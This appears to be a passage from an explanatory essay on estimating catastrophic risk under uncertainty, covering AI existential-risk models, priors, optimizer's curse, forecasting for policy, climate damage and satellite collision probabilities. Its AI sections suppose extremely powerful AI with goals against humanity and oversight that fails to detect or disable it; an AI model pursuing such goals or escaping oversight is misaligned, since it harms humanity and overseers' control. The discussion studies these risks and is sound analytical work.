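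Bates described the model as no better than Carlsmith's in general. It assumes that researchers solve alignment all at once, which may be unrealistic, while Carlsmith's simpler model includes no assumption about how alignment is solved. The simulation's advantage is that it can be used to answer questions about timing. For example, moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk because it left more time to solve alignment.

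### Four ways to survive

Instead of asking how a catastrophe could happen, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity could avoid one over the next few thousand years. They find four main ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
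- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has such a goal.

Any one of these is enough to prevent a catastrophe, so a catastrophe requires all four to fail. Its probability is the product of the four chances of failure, each conditional on the earlier failures. Cappelen and colleagues work through several sets of opinions.

| | Technical plateau succeeds | Cultural plateau succeeds | Alignment succeeds | Oversight succeeds | Probability of catastrophe |
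|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to succeed as the pessimist does, and one-ninth as likely to fail. Over four layers, their estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by a factor of 6,561. One person's uncertainty also produces a wide range: if each layer has between a 5% and a 25% chance of success, the probability of catastrophe is between 32% and 81%.

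Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it is hard to justify an estimate below 5%. Suppose there is an 80% chance that one of the plateaus keeps AI from becoming extremely powerful. To get below 5% overall, one must still give alignment or oversight more than a 75% chance of saving us in the remaining cases. They think that is a strong claim, given the obstacles to both. Their argument shifts some of the burden of proof to optimists, who have to say which layer will prevent catastrophe and why.

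However, this model still multiplies probabilities. Catastrophe requires four failures here and six steps in Carlsmith's model, so someone who avoids extreme probabilities can lower the result by adding layers just as easily as by adding steps. But Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, points out that incomplete lists bias the two kinds of estimate in opposite directions. Missing routes to catastrophe make an estimate like Carlsmith's too low, while missing routes to survival make one like this too high. One such route to survival is that many powerful AI systems might keep each other in check without people controlling any of them. Dung proposes using estimates like Carlsmith's as a lower bound and estimates like this one as an upper bound.

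A person who agrees with Carlsmith's later figure of more than 10% by 2070 can't consistently give each of the four layers a 50% chance of failing, because that implies only a 6.25% risk over thousands of years. (The two definitions of catastrophe differ slightly, since Cappelen and colleagues don't count a mere loss of political control.) The bounds depend on the numbers that go into them, though, so if Carlsmith overestimated the probabilities of his six steps, the true risk could be below his "lower bound".

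In a reply to their critics, Cappelen and colleagues agree that their method gives an upper bound, and are willing to add rival AI systems as a fifth way to survive. But they doubt they have missed much. They compare the problem to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. After listing the obvious reasons the friend might not come, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, they would find it odd if the actual reason wasn't on the list. This comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is, because people have plenty of experience with missed parties but none with civilisations surviving extremely powerful AI.

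### Does indifference make catastrophe more likely?

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that even someone with no opinion about the four layers should put the risk above 6.25%. AI may be the best tool for overseeing AI, in which case some methods of oversight will work only if alignment has succeeded. Suppose oversight has a 50% chance of working, divided equally between methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that don't. If alignment fails, the methods that rely on it fail too, and Grossi takes the chance of oversight to be 25%. The probability of catastrophe is then

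0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

This is one and a half times 6.25%, although Grossi calls it an increase of roughly a third. He then adds methods of oversight that rely on a research ban. Oversight now keeps only a third of its 50% chance of success if both the ban and alignment fail, which raises the probability of catastrophe to 10.4%.

The calculation works only if methods that don't rely on aligned AI are equally likely to succeed whether or not alignment does. For example, in 100 equally likely futures where both plateaus have failed, alignment would succeed in 50, and oversight without aligned AI would work in 25. If those 25 are spread evenly, half of them fall among the 50 futures where alignment fails, so oversight has a 25% chance of working there, which is Grossi's figure. But Grossi also accepts Cappelen and colleagues' definition, under which oversight counts only where alignment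 has failed. All 25 must then fall among those 50 futures, so the chance that oversight works there is 50% again, and the probability of catastrophe returns to 6.25%.

With the same definition, the three-way division makes catastrophe *less* likely. Imagine 120 futures in which no technical barrier stops AI. A ban succeeds in 60, alignment succeeds in 30 of the others, and neither succeeds in the remaining 30. Oversight works in 60 of the 120. It relies on a ban in 20 of these, on aligned AI in 20, and on neither in 20. The last 20 all fall among the 30 futures with neither a ban nor aligned AI, which leaves 10 that end in catastrophe. After allowing for a 50% chance of a technical barrier, the probability of catastrophe is 4.2%, less than half of Grossi's 10.4%.

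Grossi's underlying point holds without the arithmetic. Failed alignment makes oversight less likely to work, and Cappelen and colleagues themselves say that AI systems in conflict with humanity would be harder to control. Someone who gives oversight a 50% chance in isolation should give it less once alignment has failed, which raises the probability of catastrophe. But this adjustment depends on a belief about how AI would behave, and that belief doesn't follow from indifference between the layers. Someone whose 50% was already conditional on alignment having failed doesn't need to lower it.

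Grossi also worries that pursuing one layer could weaken another. A ban might cut off funding for safety research and then fail, leaving people with outdated methods for controlling the AI that eventually appears. He thinks the model doesn't really represent this. It can if estimators judge the chance of oversight for worlds where a ban has been tried and has failed, but they could easily forget to do this.

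Grossi considers adding a layer for all the ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. If we give this layer a 50% chance of working, the probability of catastrophe halves to 3.1%. If it turns out to contain four separate ways to survive, and we give each a 50% chance, the probability falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving this layer any number, and Dung likewise doubts that anyone can estimate the chance of something they can't describe.

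Their doubts are reasonable, but the probability of catastrophe falls from 3.1% to 0.39% because each of the layer's four parts gets a 50% chance of working, not because the layer is divided. Someone who gives the whole layer a 50% chance of working, and thinks its four parts equally promising, should give each part about a 16% chance if the others have failed. The probability of catastrophe then stays at 3.1%. Giving each part 50% raises the chance that at least one works from 50% to 94%, and justifying that increase would require evidence about those four ways of surviving.

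## Why can admitting ignorance make a remote danger look larger?

A thought experiment about a humble cosmologist shows what can happen when someone is pushed to give a probability for something he knows almost nothing about. A journalist asks him how likely it is that our universe is a computer simulation whose makers will one day switch it off, killing everyone. He says he doesn't know. When pressed, he says the probability is at least 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but that he has no idea of its order of magnitude. He therefore gives a credence of 1% to the range from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻⁹⁹, another 1% to the next power of ten, and so on, up to a final 1% for the range from 10% to 100%.

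The newspaper then reports that a renowned cosmologist predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown. He demands a retraction, because his median estimate was 10⁻⁵⁰ and he had only meant that he didn't know the chance.

### From "I don't know" to 1 in 230

The journalist did the sum correctly. The cosmologist's credences form a log-uniform distribution, the kind that Sandberg and colleagues used for most factors in the Drake equation. The density of his credence at a risk *r* is 1/(*r* × 100 ln 10), where ln 10 is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. The mean is therefore

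∫ *r* × 1/(*r* × 100 ln 10) d*r* ≈ 1/(100 ln 10) ≈ 1/230 (from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1)

or 0.43%. Nearly all of this comes from the top power of ten. Risks between 10% and 100% average 39% under this distribution, so a credence of 1% in that range contributes 0.39 percentage points. The next power of ten adds 0.04, and the other 98 together add less than 0.005. The headline mostly reflects the 1% credence that he gave to a world in real danger.

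The lower limit of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ was arbitrary, and the mean depends on it. If the lower limit is 10⁻ᵏ, the mean is about 1/(*k* ln 10).

| Lowest risk considered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁵ | 4.3% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0.43% |
| 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.22% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ | 0.04% |

A cosmologist who lowers the smallest risk considered from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻²⁰⁰ therefore halves the mean risk. No probability can exceed 100%, so widening the range can only add lower values, and each one takes a little credence from the higher ones. As the lower limit approaches zero, so does the mean.

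The same prior can thus make ignorance look alarming, because its mean of 1 in 230 is vastly larger than its median of 10⁻⁵⁰, or reassuring, because extending its range further down lowers the mean. If the range instead widens in both directions around a fixed median, the mean rises, as it did for log-normal risks. Widening the range from between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ to between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1, for example, raises the mean from about 0.002% to 4.3%.

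### Is this what total ignorance looks like?

One reply is that the cosmologist expressed a strong opinion, not total ignorance, because he was 99% confident that the risk was below 10%. He could just as well have claimed ignorance of the order of magnitude of the chance that the universe *escapes* shutdown, and spread his credence evenly over the powers of ten for that chance instead. The mean chance of escape would then be 1 in 230, and the probability of shutdown would be 99.6%.

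Statisticians have a standard recipe for choosing a prior when they have little information, which they call the Jeffreys prior after Harold Jeffreys. It gives equivalent answers whether one describes the unknown as a probability, as odds or on some other scale. For a quantity that can have any positive size, such as the standard deviation of a bell curve, the recipe does give equal credence to every order of magnitude. But a probability has a ceiling as well as a floor, and for the probability *p* of a yes-or-no event the recipe gives a density of

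1/(π√(*p*(1 − *p*)))

This curve is U-shaped, with about 6% of the credence on probabilities below 1% and another 6% on probabilities above 99%. It is symmetric between the event happening and not happening, so its mean is 50%.

An estimate of the chance that the universe will be switched off should start far below 50%, because most things that could conceivably be true are false. Reasoning that led to 50% would also give the universe a 50% chance of resting on the back of a giant turtle. The cosmologist has reason to think a switch-off is more likely than the turtle, because philosophers have argued that we may live in a simulation, but he doesn't know how much an argument of that kind should count. The Jeffreys prior suits someone who is about to learn from repeated trials, such as coin tosses, and he can't use it to work out how persuasive an argument is.

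With enough data, the choice of prior would hardly matter, since two people with different priors usually end up agreeing. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) point out in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that there is little data on catastrophes that have never happened, so the choice of prior matters far more than in most of science. Historical data don't always help either. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that a laboratory accident in influenza research would cause a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, yet they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

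### Should the cosmologist press the button?

The thought experiment continues with an objection to acting on the mean. An inventor has built a planet-sized device that would hypnotise any makers of our simulation into protecting us forever, but using it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. The cosmologist has five minutes to decide whether to use it, and nobody will ever be able to build another. By his mean estimate, using it cuts the risk from 1 in 230 to 1 in 1,000. Yet it seems mad to take a real risk with everyone's life to stop beings when he has no hard evidence that they exist.

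The median is also a poor guide. Suppose someone is 49% confident that there is a bomb under the house that is certain to explode, and 51% confident that there is no bomb. The median estimate of the risk of an explosion is zero, so someone acting on it would refuse even a perfectly safe evacuation.

A better explanation of why pressing the button seems mad is that the cosmologist doesn't believe his own numbers. He chose them to sound modest, without asking whether he would bet as if there were a 1 in 100 chance that the risk of shutdown exceeds 10%. If he drops that top power of ten and spreads the credence over the other 99, the mean falls to about 1 in 2,300 and he should leave the button alone. The decision also reverses if he keeps the top power but sets the lowest risk below about 10⁻⁴³⁴, because the mean then falls below 1 in 1,000. No one has an opinion precise enough to choose that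 lower limit, so he shouldn't stake the universe on it.

A more general objection is that using the mean gives more weight to dangers that are hard to disprove. Craters and telescopes let us rule out frequent strikes by huge asteroids, but we have no comparable evidence against impatient simulators. Evidence should make this difference, though. If the cosmologist's distribution described a constant risk *per year*, the universe's survival for 13.8 billion years would count heavily against the high values, and his mean would fall from 1 in 230 to about 1 in 3 trillion a year. (Survival is weaker evidence if one thinks that observers could only ever have found themselves in a universe that survived.) When a danger leaves no such traces, its probability stays where the prior put it, so it is important to choose the prior carefully.

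### When the argument itself may be wrong

So far the doubt has been about the size of a risk. A scientific report may instead give a precise and very low figure, and leave the reader wondering whether the reasoning behind it is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a report really gives the probability of catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. Writing X for the catastrophe, the overall probability is

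P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and would put the risk at 1% if it were. The possibility of a flaw contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000, to the reader's overall estimate. The possibility that the argument is sound adds only about one in a billion, so the total is still about 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the report's figure.

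The same formula can lower an estimate. If an argument gives a 95% probability of catastrophe, but has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the reader would put the risk at 10% in that case, then

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.78

so the probability falls to 78%. We can see why the direction differs by rearranging the formula:

P(X) − P(X | sound) = P(flawed) × [P(X | flawed) − P(X | sound)]

Doubt about an argument moves the estimate towards what one would believe without that argument. This almost always raises an extremely low estimate and lowers an extremely high one. The shift can't be larger than the probability of a flaw, so a small chance of a flaw can greatly change an estimate of one in a billion but has little effect on one of 10%.

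Serious flaws are much more common than one in a billion. Ord and colleagues cite a study suggesting that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. They divide the possible mistakes into three kinds:

- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it from within.
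- **Model:** The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left out one reaction, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected.
- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, for example by creating a black hole or a form of matter that converts everything it touches. One safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York, used about 30 steps to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers found a gap in the safety case. It relied on the fact that natural collisions had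 not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be around to notice if they had. The repaired argument put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety case doesn't necessarily mean the danger is greater.

Independent arguments reduce the problem. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any black holes would evaporate at once, and separately that any that didn't evaporate would keep their electric charge, which would make them easy for ordinary matter to stop. If both claims were wrong, the survival of very dense stars under bombardment by cosmic rays would still show that such black holes were harmless to the Earth. The danger would be real only if all three arguments failed. Even so, one of the physicists went too far in speaking of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) criticises the remark for neglecting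 the chance that the arguments are flawed. If that chance were one in a million, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 10⁻³⁴ to justify the figure.

The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and that the safety case has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. For the collider to be acceptable, the risk if flawed must then be below 0.15%, and they say nobody had given a substantial reason to set it that low. But nothing in the formula shows that it should be anywhere near 0.15% either. The formula takes the reader's background opinion as an input, so someone who starts with the cosmologist's prior will get a number no better than his.

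Critics worried that this reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since no argument that it is safe is infallible. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible way for a pencil to end the world, not dropping it is just as likely to cause catastrophe as dropping it, so the two risks cancel. For colliders, however, physicists had described how a disaster might happen. The formula is therefore most useful when there is a specific mechanism to worry about and a specific argument that it won't operate.

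### Does not knowing mean that it will be fine?

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) draws a different lesson from ignorance. No one foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring when their use began, and he says the same is true of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is unlikely, including the one where AI destroys us, and he concludes that we should go ahead with AI.

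In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) describes the fallacy as arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He asks us to imagine astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. We would have no idea what would happen, but few people would find that reassuring.

Alexander considers three ways to defend Cowen's argument. The first is to say that new inventions have never wiped out humanity, so the risk must be close to zero. But someone else could count the times when a more intelligent species of human replaced an older one, and conclude that the risk is close to 100%. Past cases don't settle the matter until someone shows which ones resemble AI. The second is to list a hundred possible outcomes and give each a 1% chance. But the result then depends on how long the list is, and there is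 no reason the outcomes should be equally likely. The third is to treat the risk as zero until someone proves otherwise. Alexander compares this to the early days of COVID-19, when doctors saw the lack of studies on whether the virus spread between people as a reason not to worry.

These are good objections to "it will be fine", but they don't answer another argument in Cowen's essay. He thinks the long period of stability many Americans have known is ending whatever happens with AI, so refusing to build it wouldn't keep the world as it is. If the results of both choices are unknown, ignorance alone is no reason to prefer either one. Choosing between them requires comparing how likely each is to end badly, and Cowen says nobody can make that kind of estimate.

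Alexander's own rule is that someone who is totally uncertain about a claim should give it 50%, and that any other figure needs a specific case behind it. His example is the question "are bloxors greeblic?", where neither word means anything. The rule works for that one question, but applying it to several can give inconsistent probabilities. If we know nothing about the starship, the rule gives a 50% chance that the aliens will kill us, 50% that they will only trade with us and 50% that they will ignore us, which adds up to 150%. Dividing the possibilities into "yes" and "no" is as much a choice as dividing them into a hundred scenarios. Alexander doesn't use the rule for AI, and put the chance that it causes human extinction at 33% after a lot of thought about the particular arguments.

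A similar mistake can exaggerate a danger. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* criticises people who go from being unable to rule something out to giving it a probability large enough to dominate their decisions. One argument it quotes starts with a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people. That makes 10⁴⁸ expected lives, so reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰ would be worth 10²⁸ lives. But being unable to rule out such a future shows only that its probability is above zero. Someone could equally replace the cautious-sounding 0.01% with 10⁻³⁰, which would make the expected number of lives 10²⁶ times smaller.

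### Are the most alarming estimates too high?

Even if each estimate of a danger is as likely to be too high as too low, the highest estimate on a list is probably too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose three investments are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each value with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. The investment that looks best will appear to be worth 0.85 on average, because it is the one with the highest error. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated what the object was worth.

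Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards a prior expectation, moving less reliable estimates further. If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, the estimate should move halfway. If the errors have twice the standard deviation of the true values, it should move four fifths of the way. This resembles the correction for a flawed argument, because in both cases one relies less on an unreliable estimate and more on what one would have believed without it. Someone whose credence already takes the prior into account doesn't need to correct it again.

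The blogger titotal (2026) applied the idea to lists of threats to humanity in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* In a simulation, a researcher estimates the chance that each of 100 threats will cause extinction. Most of the true probabilities are tiny, and only about two thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth. The researcher then picks the threat with the highest estimate. In a typical run, that estimate was about 1 in 100, but the true chance was about 1 in a million. The median overestimate was a factor of 60,000.

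The effect is worst for speculative dangers. When titotal made half of the threats, the speculative ones, ten times more uncertain than the others, the top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, although its true probability was about a quarter as high. For comparison, Ord's published estimates put the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war.

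The factor of 60,000 depends heavily on the assumptions. One critic pointed out that the true risks in the simulation covered about two orders of magnitude while the errors covered about eight, so the errors were bound to determine the ranking. titotal reran it with true risks that varied more and errors that varied less, and the typical overestimate fell to a factor of somewhat more than 100. The result also depends on the starting distribution, in which true risks begin at one in ten million and become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, so only one threat in 100,000 has a true risk above 1%. Any estimate of 1% is then almost certainly wrong, whatever the reasons behind it. People who think AI is unusually dangerous would reject that distribution, and the simulation can't show that they are wrong.

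The simulated researcher also never learns more about a threat after estimating it. Another critic argued that several people came to worry about AI independently, often before anyone had ranked it against other dangers. The critic added that later evidence about what AI systems can do has strengthened the case for concern. titotal replies that groups can share the same errors, and that we ask people about AI rather than supervolcanoes because someone has already ranked it highly. The curse is a good reason to lower an estimate when little supports it except its place at the top of a list. How far to lower it depends on the quality of the evidence for that danger.

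Correcting for the curse doesn't always change which danger to work on. If all the estimates are equally unreliable, the correction shrinks them all in the same way, and the danger with the highest estimate is still the best choice. If some are much more reliable than others, a well-understood danger with a lower estimate can rank above a speculative one after the correction.

### Should governments use these numbers?

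In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore estimates of existential risk from AI. They think a forecaster can justify a probability using past cases, a trustworthy theory or a good track record, and that none of these is available for human extinction caused by AI. No past event is similar enough. Physics lets astronomers work out how often large asteroids strike from the frequency of small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, while forecasters with excellent records on other questions gave 0.38%.

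They argue that a track record can't settle who is right because it hardly reveals whether someone overestimates rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same except that she never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. Averaged over all events, the first forecaster's expected lead on a common scoring rule is around 1 in 10,000. Chance variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so it would take about 100 million forecasts to be confident who was better.

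The figure would be far smaller if the test used only rare events. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, that is good evidence that the forecasts were too high, since correct forecasts would have only a 5% chance of producing that result. But the test would measure how well the person judges those events, which may have little in common with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument when they doubt that skill at forecasting elections carries over to forecasting extinction.

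They also suspect that scoring rules inflate forecasts. A forecaster unsure whether a risk is tiny or large gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of the range, but they think the median may be closer to what the forecaster believes. Reporting the mean doesn't inflate the forecast, though, because the median is the wrong number to bet on.

Their remaining argument is about democracy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and a number based on someone's intuition is not such a reason. This is a serious objection to using a forecast to justify a law, but it doesn't settle what an official should believe about the danger, and a decision not to act also depends on an opinion about how likely the danger is. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point by comparing AI to the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers had no large statistical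 trials to draw on when they warned against the launch. Anyone who has to choose, with doing nothing as one of the options, has only rough and disputed probabilities to use.

A rough probability is sometimes enough to judge a policy. If a policy would completely prevent a catastrophe and cost a thousandth of the harm, it is worth paying for when the probability of that catastrophe is above 0.1%. Both medians from the tournament are above that threshold. If the policy cost a fiftieth of the harm, the probability would have to exceed 2%, and only the AI experts' median does. The disagreement between forecasters therefore matters much more for expensive policies than for cheap ones.

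Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position by a different argument. They favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development because they think these would probably increase the danger. One of their readers replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a good policy should also work well if the risk turns out to be high.

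### When the damage accelerates

These disputes all concern how likely a catastrophe is, but uncertainty can also change how much harm to expect. *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* (Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues, 2014) makes this argument in response to politicians who cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cutting emissions.

Their unknown is how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled from its level before industry. They keep the mean at 3°C and widen the spread around it. Economists generally assume that damage accelerates, so that each extra degree does more harm than the one before. As a simple illustration, suppose the damage equals the square of the warming, *T*². Then

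E[*T*²] = (E[*T*])² + Var(*T*)

If warming is certain to be 3°C, the damage is 9 units. If warming averages 3°C but is uncertain, the expected damage is about 9.3 units with a standard deviation of 0.5°C and about 15 with a standard deviation of 2.5°C. Expected damage rises because the extra harm in the hotter cases outweighs the harm avoided in the cooler ones.

Jensen's inequality applies here too. Uncertainty made survival more likely when civilisation faced the same unknown risk every century, but here the convex curve is the damage, so uncertainty about warming raises the expected damage. This argument concerns the severity of the harm, and it assumes that damage keeps accelerating over the whole range of possible warming. If a certain amount of warming would already destroy civilisation, further warming couldn't make the loss much worse. The curve would level off, and more uncertainty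 could then reduce the expected damage.

Lewandowsky and colleagues also calculate the probability of passing different temperatures, and the effect of uncertainty depends on the temperature chosen. As the standard deviation grows from 0.5°C to 2.5°C, the probability of more than 5°C of warming rises from 0.06% to 14.5%. But the probability of more than 2°C falls from about 99% to about 58%, because the wider distribution also includes many more cases of mild warming.

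## Does poorer data make a collision less likely?

Unlike the danger from warming, which lies at one end of a scale, the danger of a satellite collision lies in a narrow range in the middle, because two objects collide only if the distance between them at their closest approach is almost zero. As poorer data widen the range of possible distances, the probability of a collision first rises and then falls. Engineers have therefore had to decide whether a low probability that comes from poor data is reassuring.

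This estimate isolates the effect of spreading credence over more possibilities. It doesn't multiply the probabilities of separate steps, so correlation between steps can't affect it, and there is no dispute about which average to use. The probability can still fall as uncertainty grows.

### The rise and the fall

Suppose two objects move along a single line, and the distance between them is negative if the second passes on the far side of the first. They collide if the true distance is between −1 and 1. The distance estimated from tracking data is 3, with an error that follows a bell curve.

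| Standard deviation of the error | Probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003% |
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 30 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 0.8% |

With an error of 0.5, the collision zone begins four standard deviations from the estimate, so almost no credence falls inside it. As the error grows, more of the curve's tail falls in the zone, and the probability of a collision peaks at about 16% when the error is close to 3. By then the curve is fairly flat across the zone, and widening the curve further mostly moves credence to distances far beyond the zone on both sides. For large errors the probability is close to 0.8 divided by the error, so doubling the error roughly halves the probability.

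In a real encounter, analysts work in a plane perpendicular to the objects' relative motion. The collision zone in that plane is a disc whose radius is the sum of the two objects' radii. When the position error is far larger than the level at which the collision probability peaks, doubling the error in both directions cuts the probability to a quarter. Engineers call this decline probability dilution.

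Tracking improves as an encounter approaches, so operators usually see the curve in reverse. The probability starts low, rises, and then falls sharply. In *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025) mention the asteroid 2024 YR4 as a recent example. They also describe an encounter between TIMED, a working satellite that couldn't manoeuvre, and the defunct Cosmos 2221. The probability kept rising until their closest approach, but they missed each other.

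### The case against the collision probability

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) argue in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that dilution, in which poorer data can lower the calculated probability of a collision, exposes a fault in using probability to represent ignorance. They imagine two satellites on a collision course, one of which has a badly controlled thruster that pushes it in a random direction. A stronger push makes the satellite's path vary more, which makes a miss more likely. Uncertainty about the path has no such effect, but the calculation treats it the same way.

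Poor data also limit how high the calculated collision probability can be. If the position error is ten times the combined radius of the two objects, the calculation gives at least a 99.5% probability of a miss, even when the best estimate is a direct hit. Errors of that size are normal, since satellites are metres across and their predicted positions are usually uncertain by hundreds of metres.

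Operators know this and act on very small probabilities. Balch and colleagues examined a NASA threshold that treated any probability above 0.044% as high risk. The chance that a head-on collision triggers no warning is roughly this threshold divided by the ceiling, the highest probability that can be calculated for a given error. When the error is ten times the combined radius, the ceiling is 0.5%, so about 9% of head-on collisions trigger no warning and 91% do. At twenty times the radius, 65% trigger a warning. Beyond about 34 times, the ceiling is below the threshold and none do. If the combined radius is five metres, no warning is possible until the error drops below about 170 metres.

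Balch and colleagues trace the problem to a general result, the false confidence theorem. Let θ be the true value of some unknown quantity. A method turns data into a probability distribution over the possible values, and the density of that distribution has a finite maximum. Then for any θ, and any α and *p* strictly between 0 and 1, there is a set *A* of values that doesn't contain θ and for which

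P(the method gives *A* a probability of at least 1 − α) ≥ *p*

The outer probability is over the data sets that θ might produce. If α is 0.01 and *p* is 0.99, for example, there is a false claim that the method will give at least 99% probability in at least 99% of those data sets.

The proof draws an interval around the true value. The probability of this interval is at most its length times the highest density. That density can vary with the data, but one can choose a limit that it stays below with probability *p*. If the interval's length is α divided by this limit, then with probability *p* the interval gets at most α, and the false claim that the true value lies outside it gets at least 1 − α. In the example on a line, an error of 30 keeps the density below 0.0134, so the zone from −1 to 1 never gets more than 2.7%. If the objects are going to collide, the false claim that they will miss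 therefore always gets at least 97.3%.

Balch and colleagues blame the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its opposite must add up to 100%. Any probability the calculation takes from "collision" must go to "no collision", although the data may support neither.

They propose drawing a region around each object's estimated position and manoeuvring whenever the regions come close enough for a collision. If each region extends four standard deviations, it contains its object about 99.9% of the time, and a pair on a collision course would go undetected at most 0.227% of the time. The regions grow as the data get worse, so poor tracking produces more warnings. Balch and colleagues present the 0.227% as a cap on the rate of collisions, but the actual rate would be far lower because almost no close approach would end in a collision.

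### Is the confidence really a mistake?

A Bayesian, who treats probability as a degree of belief to update on evidence, can accept the theorem and deny that it reveals a fault. Space is large and satellites are small, so two objects we know nothing about will probably miss each other, and a low probability of collision is then correct.

Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, compare this to two cars in a large car park. If we learn that the cars are near opposite sides, we can be confident that they aren't next to each other. If we know only that both are somewhere in the car park, we should still think it unlikely that they are, because the car park is large, but better information could easily overturn that conclusion.

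The theorem also lets us choose the false claim after looking at the truth. Once a lottery has drawn a number, we can point to the claim that this number would not win. Everyone confidently believed that claim beforehand, and they were wrong, but they had not reasoned badly. Martin (2024), who helped prove the theorem, concedes part of this in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, writing that such claims obviously exist, in a sense, and that this is partly why most statisticians haven't taken the theorem very seriously.

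Martin then shows that the problem also affects claims that a quantity lies outside a convex region (one with no dents or holes), as well as claims about tiny intervals. "No collision" is a claim of the first kind. Tracking errors make close passes look more distant than they are, because an estimate has more room to land further out than further in. Carpenter and colleagues explain that the estimated squared distance is, on average, the true squared distance plus the variances of the errors. They simulated 10,000 predictions of a direct hit between objects with a combined radius of 10 metres, using an error of 100 metres in each direction, and 99.5% of the predictions showed a miss.

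In one of Martin's examples, the true distance equals the standard error, so the target isn't small compared with the error. Whatever the data, the calculation gives more than 60% probability to the distance being greater than it really is.

In *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, Carmichael and Williams (2018) find an even stronger effect in a problem with very little data. An analyst sees one random number drawn from between 0 and 10 and another from between 0 and 1, but doesn't know either maximum and wants to estimate their product. With a standard prior, the calculation almost never gives a probability above 50% to the range from 4 to 16, although the true product is 10.

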